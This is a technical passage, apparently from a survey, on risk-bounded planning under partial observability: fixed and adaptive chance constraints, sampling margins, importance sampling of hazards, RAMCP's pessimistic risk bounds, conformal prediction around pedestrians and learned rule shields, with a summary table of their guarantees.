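ConstrainedZero's observed failure rates match the targets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a target of 1%. The results with a fixed threshold are surprising, since a strict limit should be safer. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit takes no account of the outcomes of the planner's actions. Another possible cause is that the search multiplies the score of every action above the limit by zero. If every action is above the limit, all the scores are zero and the risk no longer influences the choice.

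Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may lead to deviations from the target when the planner relies on approximations. In Light Dark, the belief consists of 500 particles, so the smallest nonzero immediate risk it can represent is 0.2%. The algorithm adds no margin for states those particles omit. The measured failure rates include the effects of belief error because they are based on what happened to the true state, but they cover only the three tested models.

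### Adding a margin for sampling error

A planner can account for sampling error by requiring that the estimated risk plus a margin stay below $\Delta$. As in the earlier calculation for certifying a policy, it simulates the chosen policy from $K$ independent start states and counts the failures. The policy passes if a true risk of $\Delta$ would produce that many failures or fewer at most 5% of the time.

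With $\Delta = 1\%$ and 500 simulations, the policy passes with at most one failure. With 10,000 simulations, it passes with up to 83 failures, an observed rate of 0.83%, which is 0.17 percentage points below $\Delta$. Hoeffding's inequality would require a margin of 1.2 points at this sample size, so even a policy with no failures would not pass.

These limits apply to one test. A planner that tests four policies at each of 100 steps runs 400 tests, and each has a chance of wrongly passing a dangerous policy. Dividing the 5% equally among them leaves 0.0125% per test, which lowers the number of permitted failures from 83 to 65. The planner must also run new simulations for each test, because the search favoured actions that did well in its own simulations, partly by luck, and reusing those simulations would make the chosen policy look too safe.

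The margin covers states that a fresh, independent draw from the exact belief misses by chance, but not states that earlier updates have already lost. If the lost states have a total probability of at most $u$, the planner can keep the overall limit by testing against $\Delta - u$. With $u = 0.1\%$, the first test would permit 74 failures in 10,000 simulations instead of 83. Running more simulations can make the statistical margin arbitrarily small, but has no effect on $u$.

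### Drawing dangerous states more often

If the designer knows which states are dangerous, the planner can draw them more often than they really occur and correct for this with weights. It draws each state with probability $q(s)$ instead of its belief probability $b(s)$ and gives it the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{b(s)}{q(s)}$$

If $f_i$ is 1 when the simulation from particle $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability is the average of $w(s_i)\,f_i$. This estimate is correct on average if $q$ gives positive probability to every state from which the policy can fail.

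Suppose a dangerous state has a belief probability of 0.0001 and the planner draws it at a rate of 0.1. Each particle in that state then has a weight of 0.001. The other states share the remaining draws, so each of their particles has a weight of about 1.11.

| | Ordinary sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the dangerous state is drawn | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Weight of a particle in that state | 1 | 0.001 |
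| Particles for a one-in-a-million chance of a miss | 138,000 | 138 |
| Particles to estimate its probability with a typical error of 10% | 1 million | 900 |

Targeted sampling needs only about a thousandth as many particles in both cases. It also works for the rock that looks safer with each reading, because 138 particles are always enough if the planner keeps drawing the dangerous case at a rate of 0.1. A planner with a chance constraint can use the falling weight to judge when the remaining risk has become acceptable.

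Thrun, Langford and Verma used this idea in their risk-sensitive particle filter, which draws states in proportion to their probability multiplied by a measure of how much harm overlooking them would cause. Luo and colleagues extended DESPOT by applying importance sampling to whole scenarios, which helps when the danger comes from a series of unlikely events. In the grid, six overshoots in a row have a probability of 0.000064. If the planner simulates each overshoot with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, the series occurs in 1.6% of simulations, and each of those simulations has a weight of $0.4^6$, or 0.0041.

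The method requires the designer to name the hazards. The planner must be able to generate the corresponding states or events, and must have their true probabilities to calculate the weights. A plain black-box simulator meets only some of these requirements, because it returns successors at their natural rates without giving their probabilities. If 20 named hazards share the 0.1 rate equally, each has a rate of 0.005. Covering all of them with a one-in-a-million chance of missing any then takes about 3,400 particles, compared with about 168,000 under ordinary sampling.

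This sampling method does not help with hazards the designer forgot to list. In the example, the planner draws unlisted states about 10% less often than under ordinary sampling, so it needs about 11% more particles to track a forgotten hazard equally well. Whether a state is dangerous can also depend on the next action. Being in $g_{13}$ is harmless until the robot moves east, so the list has to include states from which a plausible action causes harm, as well as states that are already unsafe.

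Ordinary resampling can undo the benefit of oversampling dangerous states in one step. Suppose 100 of 1,000 particles are in the dangerous state with a weight of 0.001 each, and the rest have a weight of about 1. The 100 particles together have about a ten-thousandth of the total weight. If the planner draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to weight, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is in the dangerous state. The planner should therefore also favour dangerous states when it resamples, and correct the weights again.

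The guarantee covers one set of $K$ particles drawn from a belief with known probabilities. A given hazard that the planner draws at rate $q$ is missing from the set with probability at most $e^{-qK}$. Over a longer run, the weights have to track the exact belief, and any error in them distorts the estimated risk. A shield that treats every state with positive weight as possible depends less on accurate weights, because it doesn't use their size.

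### Counting unexplored possibilities as harm

The methods so far assign no risk to a state or event until a simulation includes it. A planner can instead assume that everything it hasn't examined ends in harm. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) introduces RAMCP, a version of POMCP built on this assumption. The designer sets a payoff threshold and a risk limit $\Delta$. The planner then maximises average payoff, considering only policies whose payoff falls below the threshold with probability at most $\Delta$.

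RAMCP searches with particles, as POMCP does, but keeps a second tree for the risk calculation. Whenever a simulation reaches the planning horizon with a payoff above the threshold, the planner adds its history to this second tree and computes the exact beliefs and observation probabilities along it. Such a history has a risk of zero, and every history outside the tree has a risk of one. The planner then works backwards to get an upper bound $U$ on the risk at each node:

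$$U_a(h) = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid h,a)\; U(hao), \qquad U(h) = \min_a U_a(h)$$

For example, suppose an action can lead to three observations with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The search has found continuations with risk bounds of 1% and 5% after the first two, but has never simulated the third. The bound for the action is $0.009 + 0.004 + 0.02$, or 3.3%. Assuming the unexplored branch is harmless would give 1.3%.

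The older chance-constrained planner RAO\* makes that optimistic assumption during its search. The planner is correct once the search finishes, but may not be if time runs out. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues give an example with a risk limit of two thirds, in which RAO\* stops early and chooses a plan with an estimated risk of one quarter but a true risk of three quarters.

RAMCP's guarantee holds whenever the search stops. If $U$ is the risk bound at the root after the first search, the run's payoff falls below the threshold with probability at most $\max\{U, \Delta\}$. If $U$ is above $\Delta$, the planner can report that it has not met the risk limit and choose the actions with the lowest risk bound. An engineer can use that report to stop the robot or call for help before the first move.

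The particles affect this guarantee differently than they affect a particle-based shield's. If they omit a state, the search never simulates the observations that only this state can produce. The branches for those observations stay outside the second tree and count as certain failures, so the omission raises the risk bound. The guarantee therefore accounts for belief error, but the planner needs the full probability model for this, not just a black-box simulator.

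Two further conditions must hold for a payoff below the threshold to mean harm. First, the penalty must be large enough that a single accident takes the payoff below the threshold, however much the agent has earned. With a discount of 0.95, a penalty after 30 steps counts for only about a fifth of its nominal size. Second, states with the same observation must give the same reward for each action, as the standard algorithm assumes. An accident that the agent cannot notice would violate this assumption, and the planner would then also have to track a belief over the payoff so far, which takes more computation.

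Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues tested the planner on a robot in a hallway with rewarding but risky tasks. The largest version had 67,584 states and a horizon of 30 steps. The planner had five seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one, and the results for each risk limit were averaged over 1,000 runs. Tighter limits tended to reduce the average payoff. Allowing random choices raised the average payoff from 645 to 1,167 at a risk limit of 41%, and from 107 to 696 in a smaller hallway with a limit of 30%.

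Risk limits of 30% and 41% are far higher than a safety case would normally allow. The main obstacle to better results was the computation needed for exact belief updates. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues suggest replacing these updates with a particle filter, which would speed up the search but weaken the guarantee. A state missing from the particles could also lower the calculated risk again.

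A planner can track fewer states and still bound the risk if it records how much probability it discards. In the grid, it could keep $g_{12}$ and drop $g_{13}$, discarding $u = 2.7\%$ of the probability. Counting the dropped state as certain harm gives the move east a risk bound of 2.7%, so a 1% constraint rules it out although its true risk is 0.54%. Keeping both cells gives the exact risk and allows the move. Barenboim and Indelman apply a similar idea to action values, with a planner that uses a subset of the states and observations and bounds its loss with certainty, not only with high probability. Scarbro and Mangal's 2026 envelope shield takes the worst case over unknown sensor error rates.

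The share $u$ of the belief that a planner has discarded can grow to as much as $u/\Pr(o)$ after an observation $o$, because Bayes' theorem divides by $\Pr(o)$. If the planner has dropped 0.01% of the belief and then makes an observation that had a probability of 1%, the omitted states could account for up to 1% of the new belief. A planner that uses this kind of bound therefore has to update $u$ at every step and may have to recover the discarded states after a surprising observation.

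### Prediction regions for moving agents

People and vehicles add a different uncertainty, because the designer rarely has a reliable model of how they will move. The planner of Sheng, Yu and colleagues keeps a robot out of regions around predicted pedestrian positions. It uses adaptive conformal prediction to set each region's radius from the last 30 prediction errors, so that the pedestrian's actual position should fall outside the region in about a fraction $\delta$ of cases. The radius tends to grow when this happens more often than $\delta$, and to shrink otherwise.

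This requires no assumption about how the pedestrians move. Only the robot's own position is hidden; it must be able to see where the pedestrians went so it can measure the errors of its past predictions.

Sheng, Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the average over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{safe distance at step } t) \;\ge\; 1-\delta-\frac{\lambda_0+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

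Here $\lambda_0$ is the initial setting for the share of misses and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The guarantee reaches the full $1-\delta$ only in the limit of infinitely long runs. With their learning rate of 0.0008, the last term is $63.5/T$ if $\lambda_0$ is 0.05, like $\delta$. For a run of 100 steps, the theorem guarantees a safe distance only 31.5% of the time, and for fewer than 67 steps it guarantees nothing. Reducing the last term to one percentage point takes 6,350 steps.

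The measured safety rates of 95.1% to 98.8% are much better than this bound. With these settings, the adjustment hardly changes during a run, and the radius is nearly always the largest of the last 30 errors. If prediction errors follow the same pattern over time, a new error exceeds the previous 30 about once in 31 steps, or 3.2% of the time. The high safety rates therefore probably come from stable prediction errors, which the theorem doesn't assume, and could fall if pedestrians suddenly behaved differently.

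The prediction regions improve safety. When Sheng, Yu and colleagues kept the shield but used the predicted positions without a margin, the safety rate fell below 95% in five of the nine test conditions. Computing the regions and applying the shield raised planning time only from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds per step.

A limit on the average over time is weaker than a chance constraint for the whole run. With $\delta = 5\%$, a robot could meet this limit and still get too close to someone in five of every 100 steps in every run. All five steps could fall in the crowded crossing where a collision is most likely. The designer has to decide whether the share of time spent too close is a useful measure of harm.

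The theorem also does not account for the particle approximation. Its proof relies on the chosen action leading only to winning belief supports, and then applies the distance condition to every state in the true support. But the algorithm checks only whether the simulated states in each node form a winning set. If the states that this check misses have an average probability of $u$ per step, the bound must fall by a further $u$. Conformal prediction cannot detect this loss because it measures errors in the pedestrians' predicted positions, not in the robot's belief about its own position.

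Even a perfect belief leaves another gap. The algorithm requires the robot's current belief to be winning at every step, but the regions change with each new prediction. If a pedestrian turns towards the robot, the robot may have no allowed action, and the theorem doesn't specify what it should do then.

### Rules learned from past runs

Mazzi and colleagues build a shield without a list of possible states or a winning region. In the 2021 version, an expert writes a rule with blanks, such as "drive fast only if the probability of a clear path is at least $x$". A logic solver then fills in the blanks with the values that agree with as many decisions as possible in recorded runs of the planner, while meeting any hard requirement from the expert, such as $x \ge 0.9$.

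Before each search, the planner checks the rules against the current particles and removes the actions that break them. If no action is left, it takes a default safe action. The check adds almost no time, and the solver took less than a minute to fill in the rules.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the shield on two tasks with $2^{15}$ (32,768) particles. In Tiger, the agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for it first. In the other task, a mobile robot chooses its speed on a path with obstacles. The researchers deliberately set the exploration constant $c$ too low so that the planner would make mistakes.

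| Task | Value of $c$ | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Robot speed | 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Robot speed | 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| Robot speed | 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Robot speed | 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

The shield restored the best policy in Tiger, even though the solver had learned from runs that contained mistakes. It also improved the robot's performance when the setting was correct, by blocking seven of about 3,500 decisions. With $c = 50$, the improvement was not statistically significant. The rule covered only the highest speed, so the shield could not correct mistakes at lower speeds.

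These results are about average return, and the method doesn't prove any safety property. In Tiger, each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the wrong door with probability 0.15. After hearing it twice behind the same door, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, which satisfies a rule that requires 90%. If it then opens the other door, it still meets the tiger 3% of the time. A rule also protects only against the dangers the expert thought to include.

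The shield even accepts a belief that breaks one of its rules if that belief is close enough to one that satisfies the rule. Mazzi and colleagues measure closeness with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with no state in common, and accept distances below 0.10. They explain that a rule with a 5% limit on collision risk might reasonably allow 5.2% but should not allow 40%. But for a belief with only two states, a distance of 0.10 from a 5% risk corresponds to a risk of about 13%. A designer who wants a strict 5% limit would have to remove this tolerance.

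*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) adds rules that calculate an action's risk and compare it with a fixed limit while the robot is running. Unlike a winning region, such a rule can allow a small chance of reaching a forbidden state. The limit applies to the chosen action from the current belief, not to the whole run. If the limit is 5% and the robot takes ten actions that each carry an independent 5% risk, its total risk is about 40%.

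The rules use the share of particles in a state as its probability, so a state with no particles counts as impossible. Missing states matter less here than under an almost-sure specification because the limits are usually several percent. An estimate of a 5% risk has a typical error of 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 independent particles, but with 100 the error is 2.2 points, enough to change many decisions. In their 2023 experiments, Mazzi and colleagues also tested planners with too few particles, but they varied the number of particles and simulations together, so the results cannot separate belief error from search error.

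### Guarantees, requirements and belief error

| Approach | Guarantee | Requirements | Treatment of belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-POMCP | Aims to keep the expected cost below a limit | Black-box simulator, discrete states and actions | Assumed away |
| ConstrainedZero | Aims at a target failure probability, but the limit can rise above it | Simulator, belief filter, trained network | Assumed away |
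| Targeted sampling | Chance of missing a named hazard is at most $e^{-qK}$ | List of hazards, their true probabilities, control over sampling | Covered for named hazards in one draw, assumed away over a run |
| RAMCP | Payoff falls below the threshold with probability at most $\max\{U,\Delta\}$ | Full probability model, finite horizon, observable rewards | Inside the guarantee, through exact beliefs |
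| Conformal prediction | Safe distance for a share $1-\delta$ of the time in the long run | Visible pedestrians, an allowed action at every step | Assumed away for the robot's own position |
| Learned rules | None for safety | Expert rules, recorded runs, a default safe action | Assumed away |
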